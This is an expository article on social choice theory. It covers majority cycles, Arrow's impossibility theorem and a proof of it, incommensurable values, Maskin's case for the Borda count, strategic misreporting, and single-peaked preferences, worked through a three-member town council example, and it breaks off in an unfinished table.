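# Collective choice when people disagree about how to value outcomes

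## What people may agree or disagree about when they value outcomes

Social choice theory is the study of how a group turns its members' preferences, votes or judgements into one decision. Its founding texts were written in France in the 1780s, when Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet defended rival voting systems. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the theory its modern form in 1951, when he asked which conditions any voting system could meet, instead of examining systems one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that the same mathematics applies beyond elections, to a planner ranking public policies or a single person weighing several criteria against each other.

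Members of a group often value outcomes in different ways. One may judge them by money, another by lives saved, and a third may deny that the two can be measured on one scale. The group still has to choose, so it matters which of these disagreements it can leave unresolved.

### A council with no winner

Suppose a town council of three has money for one project. The options are a clinic, a park and a road, and the members rank them as follows.

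| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | clinic | park | road |
| Ben | park | road | clinic |
| Cal | road | clinic | park |

Social choice theorists call such a list of everyone's rankings a profile. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns any possible profile into a collective ranking or choice. With three people and three options, and ties allowed, there are 2,197 possible profiles, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), and the rule must specify a result for each of them in advance.

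The obvious rule is to compare the options two at a time and let the majority decide. Ana and Cal prefer the clinic to the park, so the clinic wins 2 to 1. Ana and Ben prefer the park to the road, so the park wins 2 to 1. But Ben and Cal prefer the road to the clinic, so the road beats the clinic 2 to 1, even though the clinic beat the park and the park beat the road.

A ranking is transitive if placing A above B and B above C means placing A above C. Each member's ranking is transitive, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In this pattern, called a majority cycle, no option beats both of the others.

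Condorcet published the discovery in 1785. In his first example, which Barnett gives in translation in *The French Connection*, 60 voters prefer candidate A to B by 33 votes to 27, B to C by 42 to 18, and C to A by 35 to 25. Condorcet called this a system that "implies contradiction", but he thought he could repair it by having the electors accept the largest majorities first and disregard a weaker one that conflicts with them. In his example that means ignoring A's narrow win over B, which leaves B on top. This method can't settle the council's choice, because all three of its majorities are the same size.

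A cycle in a group's preferences may not be a failure of reason. A person who preferred the clinic to the park, the park to the road and the road to the clinic would seem confused, but James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied to groups a standard that belongs to individuals. Arrow replied in the second edition of his book that transitivity makes a collective choice independent of the path the group takes to it.

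The council's majority preferences form a cycle, so the order of voting decides the outcome. Suppose the council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third. If it begins with clinic against park, the clinic wins and then loses to the road. If it begins with park against road, the clinic wins in the end, and if it begins with road against clinic, the park does. Whichever option sits out the first vote wins the second, so the person who sets the agenda can pick the project without changing anyone's opinion of the three. (Charles Plott showed in 1973 that path independence requires slightly less than full transitivity, because ties need not be transitive. A majority cycle fails this weaker test too.) Schwartz observes in *Cycles and Social Choice* that every choice from a cycle is also unstable under majority rule. Whatever the council adopts, two of its three members prefer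 something else and have the votes to get it.

### Ranking, dimension and reasons

Ana, Ben and Cal might come to share a ranking of the options, a dimension on which to place them, a unit for gains and losses, or a set of reasons. People who discuss "consensus" often don't distinguish between these.

A shared ranking would end the problem. List (2002), in *Two Concepts of Agreement*, calls this agreement "at a substantive level" and adds that unanimity is sufficient but not necessary to avoid cycles. For example, if only Cal on the council swapped the road and the clinic, the members would still hold three different rankings, but the clinic would beat both the park and the road, and the park would beat the road.

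List's other concept, agreement "at a meta-level", is agreement on which dimension to use in thinking about an issue. A planning committee might agree that what matters about its options is how urban or rural they are, but still disagree about how urban the town should be. If each member then likes options less the further they lie from that member's favourite, on either side, the profile is single-peaked. With three options on a line, this holds exactly when nobody ranks the middle one last. The council's profile is not single-peaked on any line, because Ana ranks the road last, Ben the clinic and Cal the park, so whichever option is in the middle, someone ranks it last. The profile is still not single-peaked after Cal's swap removes the cycle, so a shared dimension cannot be the only way out of a cycle. List also notes that a profile may happen to be single-peaked even though the members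 do not see the issue in the same terms.

People with different values and beliefs may still prefer the same policy. *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer 2006) distinguishes the value a person cares about, the person's beliefs about what a policy will do for that value, and the preference that results. In an example the paper takes from Jeremy Waldron, Christians may support religious toleration because each person answers to God for their own beliefs, secular followers of John Locke because force cannot change what people believe, Kantians because they prize autonomy, and followers of John Stuart Mill because they want ideas to compete. Waldron worries that these are four slightly different kinds of toleration, which recommend different actions in the very disputes that toleration is supposed to settle.

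Agreement is worth even less when it depends on mistaken beliefs about the facts. Two men may both prefer a duel to no duel because each overrates his own chance of winning. There may be no estimate of the odds that both could accept and that would make both want to fight. Social choice theorists call this spurious unanimity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice theory treats it as one of the few cases in which a group might reasonably disregard what all its members want. The toleration case is different because no one in it has to be mistaken about the facts.

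Shared beliefs do not guarantee a shared ranking either. In List's example, people fully agree on how a new industrial development would affect the environment but dispute whether those effects should outweigh the economic benefit. If they also shared values and weights, they would have little left to vote on, so complete agreement on reasons is the most demanding of the four.

### Units for gains and losses

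Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. A utility function represents one person's preferences with numbers, which are higher for preferred outcomes. With ordinal utility, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent the same preferences for Ana. With cardinal utility, the relative size of the gaps matters too. Suppose Ana's utilities are 10 for the clinic, 6 for the park and 0 for the road. Moving from road to park then raises her utility one and a half times as much as moving from park to clinic. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, and changing them leaves that ratio the same, just as a temperature rise that is twice another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit.

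One way to choose is to assign each person cardinal utilities, add them up and pick the option with the largest total. The invented numbers below fit the three rankings.

| | Clinic | Park | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Cal | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | **16** | 14 |
| Total with Ana's numbers doubled | **25** | 22 | 14 |
| Total with Cal's numbers doubled | 20 | 16 | **24** |

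Doubling Ana's numbers only expresses the same preferences in smaller units, yet it changes the winner from the park to the clinic. Doubling Cal's numbers instead makes the road win. The cycle is gone, but the winner now depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

The sum lacks an interpersonal comparison, which is a judgement that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another person's loss, or that one person is better off than another. Adding utilities requires only the first kind of judgement. Arrow thought that neither kind had any meaning. Comparisons are hard to justify if utility is a feeling, which each person knows only from the inside, and easier to justify if it stands for something observable, such as the resources a person has.

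Analysts who want a common unit usually pick a numeraire, a good such as money or years of life in which they express gains and losses. They might ask Ana how much she would pay to have the clinic instead of the road, ask Ben how much he would pay to have the road instead of the clinic, and compare the amounts. Agreeing to use dollars makes this comparison possible but doesn't settle whether a dollar matters as much to Ana as to Ben. A different numeraire can also put a different option first.

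### When there is no common measure

Cal might reject the exercise, saying that time saved on a road and an afternoon in a park are not amounts of the same thing. Philosophers call values incommensurable when nobody can reduce them to one common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) traces the word to Greek geometry. The diagonal of a square is longer than its side, but the Greeks, who did not recognise irrational numbers, could not say exactly how much longer. So in the original case of incommensurability, people could still rank the two things.

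Incomparability is stronger than incommensurability, although some philosophers treat the two words as synonyms. On the usual account, two options are incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. In the standard example, from Joseph Raz, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. The small-improvement argument is meant to show that the careers are not equally good either. If they were, a small improvement to the legal career, such as a slightly higher salary, would make it better than the musical career. It does not seem to, so the two careers are not equally good.

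This argument is weakest where it moves from "not better, not worse, not equal" to "incomparable". Some philosophers reply that the case is merely vague, so one of the three ordinary relations may hold, with no fact about which. John Broome's argument for a view of this kind rests on a principle to which others have found many counterexamples. More recent defenders argue instead that vagueness is the simpler explanation, since everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague and anything further would be more mysterious. Ruth Chang replies that there is a fourth relation, being "on a par". Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is the more creative, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. That last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and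 Chang thinks it implausible that one small step back up the series could destroy comparability. She concludes that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. Critics have questioned this chain of steps, and the dispute remains open.

Chang makes a simpler point that is more useful to a council. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 1997 collection, Chang argues that every comparison needs a "covering value", a respect in which one thing is better than another. "Chalk or cheese?" has no answer until someone adds "as a housewarming gift". Many supposed cases of incomparability are comparisons for which nobody has specified a covering value. A covering value may have several parts. Philosophical talent, for example, includes originality and clarity of thought.

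The psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, borrow the idea and draw a more pessimistic conclusion. They imagine a university choosing between two candidates. One scores 62 on a citation index and 4 out of 10 for teaching, and the other scores 40 and 7. Walasek and Brown deny that a higher scale called "academic quality" exists, so a lead of 22 on the index neither outweighs nor fails to outweigh a deficit of 3 in teaching. They concede that it is hard to prove a negative, and argue instead that many puzzling findings about human choice become less puzzling if people have no universal scale of value. That is some evidence about how people decide, but it does not rule out that a hiring committee could agree on a scale for the purpose at hand.

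Cal can find values incommensurable and still rank road above clinic above park, so a group rule that uses only rankings loses nothing. But if Cal finds two of the options incomparable, Cal lacks the complete ranking that the standard theory assumes everybody has. Amartya Sen's advice in that case is to accept any option that is not worse than another. The objection is that someone who follows this advice may turn down a legal career to become a clarinettist, later switch to a slightly worse legal career, and keep moving to worse options through steps that the advice permits. A single person can therefore face a problem of paths much like the council's.

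Roughly, Arrow's theorem is that no aggregation rule can meet a few modest conditions and also turn every profile of rankings over three or more options into a transitive collective ranking. Avoiding this result requires a rule that uses more information than rankings, less disagreement among members, or dropping one of the conditions. In a later paper, *Deliberation and agreement*, List calls agreement on the option itself "logically unnecessary" for meaningful collective decisions. If that is right, does a group need the same ranking, the same dimension, the same unit, the same reasons, or none of these to choose rationally?

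## What can be proved when only rankings are known

Kenneth Arrow's theorem applies to groups that know only how their members rank the options. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of members, each with a complete and transitive ranking in which ties are possible. Then no aggregation rule meets all five conditions below. For each condition, the last column gives a rule that breaks only that one.

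| Condition | Requirement | A rule that breaks only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible profile | Majority rule, used only on profiles where its result is transitive |
| Collective rationality | The collective ranking is complete and transitive | Majority rule, used on every profile |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B | Declare all options tied, whatever the members think |
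| Independence | The collective ranking of A and B depends only on how members rank A and B | The Borda count |
| No dictator | No member's strict preferences prevail on every profile | Copy Ana's ranking |

A group that gives up any one condition can therefore keep the other four, so the reasons for each condition matter. Unrestricted domain is required because a group usually adopts its rule before it knows what its members will want, and ruling out preferences in advance could be difficult, as the economist Eric Maskin notes in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024). Transitivity is meant to secure path independence. Unanimity excludes rules whose results don't depend on members' preferences, such as always following custom. A dictator, in Arrow's sense, gets their way on every profile, whatever anyone else prefers, so the term doesn't cover someone who happens to get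 their way today or a chair who only breaks ties.

Most voting rules in use break independence. The usual argument for independence is that it prevents spoilers, and Maskin gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40 per cent of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 35 per cent rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio, and 25 per cent rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump. If everyone votes for their favourite, Trump wins with 40 per cent, although 60 per cent prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to the bottom of their rankings, Kasich would win with 60 per cent. The collective order of Trump and Kasich would change even though no voter had changed how they ranked those two.

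The Borda count violates independence in another way. With three options, each member gives three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third, and the rule ranks the options by their total points. In Maskin's example, 45 of 100 members rank X above Z above Y, and the other 55 rank Y above X above Z.

| | Points from the 45 | Points from the 55 | Total | Pairwise comparisons won |
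|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 × 45 = 135 | 2 × 55 = 110 | **245** | 145 of 200 |
| Y | 1 × 45 = 45 | 3 × 55 = 165 | 210 | 110 of 200 |
| Z | 2 × 45 = 90 | 1 × 55 = 55 | 145 | 45 of 200 |

Each member gives an option one point, plus one more for every option they rank below it. The totals therefore put the options in the same order as their Borda scores. An option's Borda score is its average success in pairwise comparisons, and here the scores are 72.5, 55 and 22.5 per cent. If the 45 members change their ranking to X, Y, Z, then X keeps its 245 points but Y rises to 255 and wins, even though no member has changed their ranking of X and Y.

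Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, traces the impossibility chiefly to the combination of two requirements. The first is that a choice should not depend on what people think of unavailable options. The second, which Gibbard calls fixity, is that a single collective preference should determine every choice, whatever options turn out to be available. A group that uses the Borda count can meet either requirement, but not both. Suppose Z in the table becomes unavailable. If the members count again with only X and Y, Y wins by 55 to 45. The choice then does not depend on Z, but it departs from the original ranking, which had X on top. If they keep to the original ranking, X wins because of where 45 people placed Z, even though Z is no longer available.

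The theorem holds only when there are at least three options and finitely many members. With only two options, majority rule meets all five conditions. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is also the only rule for two options that treats all members alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that with infinitely many members, some rules without a dictator meet the other four conditions.

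### A proof in four steps

Arrow first proved that some member is decisive and then that this member is a dictator. Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, shortened both parts by looking for a member who can single-handedly move an option from the bottom of the collective ranking to the top. His argument shows that any rule that meets the first four conditions has a dictator. It starts with an arbitrary option, B.

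Step 1 shows that if every member ranks B either strictly first or strictly last, the group must also rank B strictly first or strictly last, even if its members are evenly split. If it did not, the group would rank some option A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as some other option C. Now suppose every member moves C above A. Since B is at one end of every member's ranking, they can do this without changing how they rank B against A or C. By independence, the group still ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, so by transitivity it ranks A at least as high as C. But every member now prefers C to A, so by unanimity the group ranks C strictly above A, which is a contradiction.

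Step 2. Start from a profile in which every member ranks B last. By unanimity, the group ranks B last. Let the members move B from last place to first, one member at a time, leaving the rest of their rankings alone. When all of them have done so, the group ranks B first. By step 1, B is never in the middle of the collective ranking along the way, so there is a first member whose move takes it straight from the bottom to the top. Call this member the pivot. (With infinitely many members, there might be no first one.)

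Step 3. Let A and C be any two options other than B. The table compares the profiles just before and just after the pivot's move with a third profile, called the test.

| Profile | Members who moved B earlier | Pivot | Members who have not moved B | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | B first | B last | B last | B last |
| After | B first | B first | B last | B first |
| Test | B first | A above B above C | B last | A above B above C |

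In the test profile, everyone except the pivot may order A and C as they like. Every member ranks A against B as in the "before" profile, where the group had B last, so by independence the group puts A above B. Every member ranks B against C as in the "after" profile, where the group had B first, so by independence the group puts B above C. By transitivity, it puts A above C. Independence also means that the group's ranking of A and C doesn't depend on where members place B, so whenever the pivot prefers A to C, the group ranks A above C, whatever the others prefer.

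Step 4. The pivot also dictates over pairs that include B. Repeating the first three steps with C in the role of B produces a member who dictates over every pair that does not include C, and therefore over A and B. But between the "before" and "after" profiles only the pivot's ranking changed, and the group's order of A and B changed with it. That could not have happened if someone else dictated over A and B. So this second dictator is the pivot, who dictates over every pair.

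The town council's profile is the kind used in step 3, with the park as B and Ana as the pivot. A transitive ranking that follows the majorities for the clinic over the park and the park over the road must put the clinic above the road, as Ana does, even though Ben and Cal both prefer the road to the clinic.

In *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, Nipkow (2026) gives two of Geanakoplos's proofs in a form that a computer can check.

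Arrow proved that no rule that uses only rankings meets all the conditions on every profile. It does not follow that groups cannot choose, or that every group needs a dictator, though people often read the theorem that way. Majority rule produces a consistent ranking on a great many profiles, and on the others a group can still choose by a rule that sometimes breaks one of the conditions. Sen (1999) titled his Nobel lecture *The Possibility of Social Choice*.

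### How strength of preference drops out

The theorem's conditions exclude information about strength of preference in two ways. Members submit only rankings, and independence prevents the rule from using an indirect sign of strength that rankings do contain, which is how many other options a member places between A and B.

The Borda count uses that sign, and the proof fails for it at step 1. Suppose one member ranks B, A, C and another ranks A, C, B. With three, two and one points, A gets five, B four and C three, so B comes in the middle although each member puts it at one end. Now both members move C above A, giving B, C, A and C, A, B. C gets five points, B four and A three. C has overtaken B, though neither member has changed how they rank B against C. The first member now places C directly below B, and the Borda count treats this as a weaker preference for B over C. Independence forbids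 that, and without independence the contradiction in step 1 does not arise.

Step 3 relies on the same ban. The pivot may rank A first, C second and B last in the "before" profile, but ranks B directly after A in the test profile. Independence requires the group to treat both rankings as the same preference for A over B.

Maskin gives several reasons for not simply asking people how strongly they feel. One is Arrow's, which goes back to the economist Lionel Robbins. An observer can test whether someone prefers X to Y by offering them the choice, but no similar experiment reveals how much they prefer it. Economists can derive cardinal utilities from the risks people accept in lotteries, but a person's attitude to risk is not the same as the strength of their preference.

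### Asking less of the collective ranking

Arrow required ties to be transitive too. If the group ranks A level with B, and B level with C, it must rank A level with C. The philosopher Frederic Schick challenged this requirement, which does seem demanding when ties stand for disagreement. Suppose Ana ranks A first, C second and B third, while Ben ranks B first, A second and C third, and they declare a tie whenever they disagree. A then ties with B, and B with C, but Ana and Ben both prefer A to C. Their collective strict preferences are still transitive, because if both prefer one option to a second and the second to a third, both prefer the first to the third.

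Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, a paper from 1969, proved that dropping the transitivity of ties gains very little, because every rule that meets the remaining conditions is an oligarchy. In an oligarchy, a fixed set of members get their way on anything they agree about, and the group declares a tie on anything that divides them. Gibbard named this after the *liberum veto*, the right of a single deputy to block the old Polish parliament. If the oligarchy has only one member, it is a dictatorship. If a rule treats all members alike, the oligarchy has to include everyone, so the group can rank one option above another only when nobody objects. On the council, where every pair of projects is in dispute, that rule yields a three-way tie.

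A compromise would be to allow intransitive ties only where they come from differences too small to notice. Few people can taste one extra grain of sugar in their coffee, though they can taste a hundred. In such a ranking, called a semiorder, each option can be given a score, and one option counts as better than another only if its score is higher by some minimum amount. But Blair and Pollak proved in *Collective rationality and dictatorship* that if the collective ranking must be a semiorder, there is again a dictator.

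With four options, the reason is easy to see from Gibbard's result. Suppose an oligarchy had two members, one ranking the options A, B, C, D and the other C, D, A, B. They agree only that A is better than B and that C is better than D. So the group would put A ahead of B and C ahead of D, but A would tie with D, and C with B. No scale fits this, because if A leads B and C leads D by at least the minimum, the two leads add up to at least twice the minimum. That sum equals A's lead over D plus C's lead over B, so at least one of those must also reach the minimum and can't be a tie. The same argument works for any oligarchy that can split into two camps, so an oligarchy can have only one member.

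A group that only needs to pick something could require an even weaker condition, that its strict preferences never form a cycle. Some option is then always unbeaten. Requiring a large enough majority for each strict preference prevents cycles. Suppose the group ranks one option above another only if more than two-thirds of its members prefer it. A cycle over three options would need three such majorities, whose sizes would add up to more than twice the number of members. But a member with a transitive ranking can belong to at most two of these majorities, so the cycle cannot occur.

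For *m* options, the same count gives a threshold of more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the members. A council of seven that chooses among three options therefore needs five votes to rank one above another. If it chooses among seven options, it needs all seven votes, so every member has a veto.

Other rules have much the same problem. Blair and Pollak (1982) considered all rules that avoid cycles on every profile and meet unanimity and independence. They proved that when there are more options than members, some member can veto at least a certain number of the pairwise decisions. As the number of options grows without limit, the share of pairs that some member can veto approaches 100 per cent.

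High thresholds also produce ties that a single vote does not break. May's condition of positive responsiveness would rule these out, since it requires that if two options are tied and one of them rises in somebody's ranking, that option wins. If a group also insists on this condition, one member must have a veto over every pair, meaning that whenever this person prefers A to B, the group does not rank B above A. Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein (1972) proved this in *General possibility theorems for group decisions*, as Ferejohn and Grether (1977) summarize the result in *Some new impossibility theorems*. A vetoer has less power than a dictator, because a vetoer can block an option but cannot always get their own choice. A blocked group usually stays with what it has, so a veto is most useful to a member who prefers the status quo.

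### Relaxing independence

Maskin prefers to keep the collective ranking transitive and weaken independence. His condition requires two profiles to give the same collective ranking of X and Y only when, in both profiles, each member ranks X and Y in the same order with the same number of other options between them. The collective ranking of X and Y may therefore change when someone moves Z into or out of the gap between them.

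The justification depends on what an observer who knows only the rankings should expect. Suppose a member's utilities for three options are 10, 6 and 0, and the observer treats every assignment of these utilities to the options as equally likely. If the member ranks Z between X and Y, then X and Y differ by 10. If Z is above both, they differ by 6, and if Z is below both, they differ by 4. The observer should therefore expect a larger difference when Z is in between, whatever the three numbers are. Maskin points out that rankings support no other inference of this kind, so the observer cannot tell, for instance, whether X and Y are likely to be further apart when Z is above both or when it is below both.

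The modified condition still rules out the spoiler in the Republican example. Rubio's supporters move Rubio from above both Kasich and Trump to below both, never between them, so the order of Kasich and Trump must stay the same. Voting for a single favourite fails this test, and so does a run-off between the top two. If 35 per cent supported Rubio and 25 per cent Kasich, Trump would beat Rubio in the run-off. If Rubio's supporters then moved Rubio to the bottom, Kasich would win outright with 60 per cent.

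Maskin proved that only the Borda count meets the modified independence condition together with unrestricted domain and five other conditions. The rule must treat members alike, treat options alike, and be positively responsive. If separate parts of the population arrive at the same strict ranking, the option at the top of it must also come top for the whole population, which Maskin calls ranking consistency. As the shares of the population change gradually, the collective order of two options must pass through a tie before it reverses. Nearly every rule in use meets these five conditions, so the modified independence condition distinguishes the Borda count from the others.

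A special case shows where the points come from. Suppose a third of the members rank X, Y, Z, a third rank Z, X, Y and a third rank Y, Z, X. This majority cycle is symmetrical, so a rule that treats members alike and options alike must declare a three-way tie. Two-thirds of the members put X one place above Y, and one-third put Y two places above X, so the tie means that a preference of two places offsets two preferences of one place, just as it does in the Borda count. This trade-off amounts to an interpersonal comparison, although, as Maskin observes, no such comparison appears in the conditions.

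Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, tested how much the extra conditions matter. Three options can be strictly ranked in six ways, which fall into two families. One family is ABC, BCA and CAB, and the other is ACB, CBA and BAC. Moving the top option of any ranking to the bottom gives another ranking in the same family. Gendler's rule counts Borda points separately for each family, then multiplies each family's points by two plus the share of members whose rankings belong to it, so the larger family counts for slightly more. For example, 31 members might compare A with B as follows.

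| Members | How they rank A and B | Family | A's lead in Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | A one place above B | ABC | +19 |
| 8 | B two places above A | ABC | −16 |
| 4 | B one place above A | ACB | −4 |

B beats A by one point under the Borda count. A wins under Gendler's rule, because its three-point lead in the ABC family counts for 3 × (2 + 27/31), or about 8.61, while B's four-point lead in the ACB family counts for 4 × (2 + 4/31), or about 8.52. The rule meets the modified condition because the distance and direction between A and B are enough to identify a member's family. It also treats all members alike and all options alike, respects unanimity, and never penalises an option for gaining support.

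The example proves that the modified condition and these familiar requirements do not single out the Borda count for three options, though no one would recommend weighting votes in this way. Maskin's theorem adds ranking consistency, which makes the conditions sufficient. Maskin cites a rule of Gendler's for three options that meets every condition except ranking consistency.

The gap also closes when there are four or more options. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, proved that the Borda count is then the only rule that satisfies the modified condition, equal treatment of members and of options, and unanimity. This holds for both finite and infinite electorates, and it considerably strengthens Maskin's result for most practical purposes.

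Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, in which shares can change by any amount and exact ties are always possible. He left the case of finite electorates open. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, resolved it by replacing continuity with a condition that makes sense for a finite group, namely that the rule should not be overly sensitive to small changes in voters' preferences.

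The Borda count is not the only reasonable way to relax independence. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weakened Arrow's condition differently. Their version, together with five axioms that many known voting procedures satisfy, singles out a rule called Split Cycle. It begins with majority comparisons, finds every cycle, and discards the narrowest victory in each, much as Condorcet had suggested. So the argument for the Borda count depends on whether the number of options a voter ranks between X and Y is evidence of how strongly they prefer one to the other.

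Rank positions can be poor evidence of how strongly people prefer one option to another when someone controls the list of options. Suppose the 100 members in the earlier tally start with only X and Y, and Y wins by 55 to 45. Someone then adds Z, a slightly worse copy of X, which everyone ranks directly below X. This produces the profile in the tally, and X wins by 245 points to 210. Maskin's condition permits this, because Maskin counts an option as a spoiler only if it changes the result by moving from the bottom of everyone's ranking to the top of some. Yet adding Z gives the group no information about how strongly anyone prefers X to Y. The ignorant observer could not tell the options apart, but anyone who knows that Z is a copy of X would ignore its position.

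### When members can misreport their rankings

Members can also exploit this weakness by misreporting their rankings, without adding anything to the list. Suppose the 45 members really rank X, Y, Z and the 55 rank Y, X, Z. If everyone reports honestly, Y wins the Borda count by 255 points to 245. If the 45 report X, Z, Y instead, X wins by 245 to 210. Borda reportedly replied to this kind of objection that he meant his scheme for honest people.

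A rule is strategy-proof if no member can ever get a result they truly prefer by reporting a false ranking. Suppose a rule picks exactly one winner from three or more options, works on every profile of strict rankings, and lets each option win on at least one profile. The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if such a rule is strategy-proof, it is dictatorial, meaning that one member's first choice always wins.

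The theorem does not assume independence, as Schmeidler and Sonnenschein (1978) point out in *Two Proofs of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*. Strategy-proofness serves the same purpose. Suppose A wins under a strategy-proof rule, and Ana then changes her reported ranking without lowering A against any other option. If the winner changed to B, her first ranking must have put A above B, since otherwise someone who truly held it would gain by reporting the second. Her second ranking must then also put A above B, because A has not fallen. But then someone who truly held the second ranking would gain by reporting the first and getting A. So A still wins. In particular, Ana cannot change the winner from A to B by moving C among the options she ranks below A.

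From there the proof is almost identical to Arrow's. Reny (2001) prints the two proofs in parallel columns in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*. In both, members raise B in their rankings one after another until a pivotal member changes the result, and that member is the dictator.

This matters to anyone who wants to base decisions on people's values, because a rule can respond only to what people report about them. If survey respondents know that their answers will decide something, they may answer strategically instead of honestly. The result can be bad for everyone. Suppose that in the last example the 55 expect a trick and retaliate by reporting Y, Z, X. Y then wins with 210 points, and Z comes second with 200, ahead of X with 190, even though all 100 members actually rank Z last.

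The theorem guarantees that on some profile somebody could gain by misreporting, but it doesn't establish how common such profiles are or whether the person would recognise one, so it leaves open how worrying this is in practice. The 45 members, for example, need a good idea of how the 55 will vote, and they have to act together. The theorem also covers only rules that don't involve chance. If the group draws one member's ballot at random and adopts its first choice, nobody has a reason to lie, though an option that only one member likes may win.

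Information about how strongly members prefer each option offers a way around Arrow's theorem, but members have more reason to distort it than to distort their rankings. With two options and majority rule, no one can gain by voting against their own preference. If the group instead adds up reported strengths of preference, members can gain by exaggerating even when there are only two options, as Maskin notes.

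## What can be proved when agreement is partial

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must work on every possible profile. When members agree about something, many of those profiles never arise, and majority rule may be consistent on the rest.

### Agreement on a line

Suppose the council must choose a budget of $1 million, $2 million or $3 million. Ana wants to spend as little as possible and Cal as much as possible. Ben favours $2 million and would rather spend $3 million than $1 million.

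| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $1m | $2m | $3m |
| Ben | $2m | $3m | $1m |
| Cal | $3m | $2m | $1m |

This profile is single-peaked because nobody ranks the middle budget last. The $2 million budget beats $1 million with the votes of Ben and Cal, and it beats $3 million with the votes of Ana and Ben. Ben and Cal also prefer $3 million to $1 million, so the majority ranking is $2 million first, then $3 million, then $1 million, with no cycle.

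The economist Duncan Black published the general result in 1948. If an odd number of members have strict rankings and their profile is single-peaked, majority rule ranks the options transitively. When the members are lined up from left to right by their favourites, the middle member's favourite, M, beats every other option. The middle member and everyone to that member's left prefer M to any option on its right, because M either is their favourite or lies between their favourite and that option. They are a majority, so M wins. The same argument with left and right swapped covers the options to the left of M. If M is removed, the profile is still single-peaked over the remaining options, so one of them beats all the others. Removing each winner in turn until no options are left gives a ranking, in order of removal, in which every option beats all those below it.

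With an even number of members, the result can fail because of ties. If Ana and Ben vote without Cal, $1 million ties with each of the other budgets, yet both members prefer $2 million to $3 million.

Ben's ranking prevails in the example, but he is not a dictator in Arrow's sense, because Ana's ranking would prevail if Cal shared it. A shared line also means that nobody gains by misreporting, if the group asks for favourites and adopts the middle one. If the result is lower than Cal would like, reporting a favourite higher than the true one doesn't change the middle, and reporting a lower one either leaves it there or moves it further down.

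Agreeing on what an issue is about does not guarantee a single-peaked profile. Suppose Cal thinks that $2 million would buy only a half-built clinic, and so ranks $3 million first, $1 million second and $2 million last. All three members still see the question as how much to spend and place the budgets in the same order. But majorities now prefer $1 million to $2 million, $2 million to $3 million, and $3 million to $1 million. For single-peakedness to rule out such cycles, members must agree on the dimension and on each option's position along it, and each must prefer options nearer to their favourite. Some democratic theorists hope that discussion will bring this about. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, reply that such agreement leaves little room for pluralism and may be even harder to reach than agreement on the ranking itself.

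### Weaker conditions than a shared line

Sen (1966), in *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*, found a condition that covers single-peaked profiles and several other kinds. A profile is value-restricted if every set of three options contains one that no member ranks first among the three, or one that no member ranks in the middle, or one that no member ranks last. Majority rule is then transitive, again provided that the number of members is odd and their rankings are strict.

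*A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions* (Elsholtz and List, 2005) proves the theorem using only elementary mathematics. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any two majorities of the same group share a member, so somebody prefers both A to B and B to C, and therefore ranks the options A, B, C. By the same reasoning, somebody ranks them B, C, A and somebody ranks them C, A, B. Across these three rankings, every option appears once in each place. The same is true of the other three rankings, which the opposite cycle requires. So if there is an option that nobody puts in a certain place, neither cycle can occur. If this holds for every three options, longer cycles cannot occur either, because every majority cycle over more than three options contains one over three.

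A set of three options can satisfy value restriction if members' rankings fit a shared line, if everyone ranks a polarising option either first or last, or if a compromise is nobody's first choice. Different sets of three may meet the condition in different ways, so members need no common line for all the options.

These are still strong requirements. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, point out that only 2^(*m* − 1) of the *m*! possible rankings of *m* options fit a given line. That is 4 of 6 for three options, 16 of 120 for five, and 64 of 5,040 for seven. A single dissenter can cause a cycle. If 50 members rank A, B, C, another 50 rank B, C, A, and one ranks C, A, B, then A beats B by 51 to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1, and C beats A by 51 to 50.

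Large groups can avoid cycles even when many members do not fit the line. Someone who ranks A, B, C and someone who ranks C, B, A vote on opposite sides in every comparison, so their votes cancel out. In the following group of 101, every possible ranking has at least 13 supporters.

| Ranking | Members | Opposite ranking | Members | Left after cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
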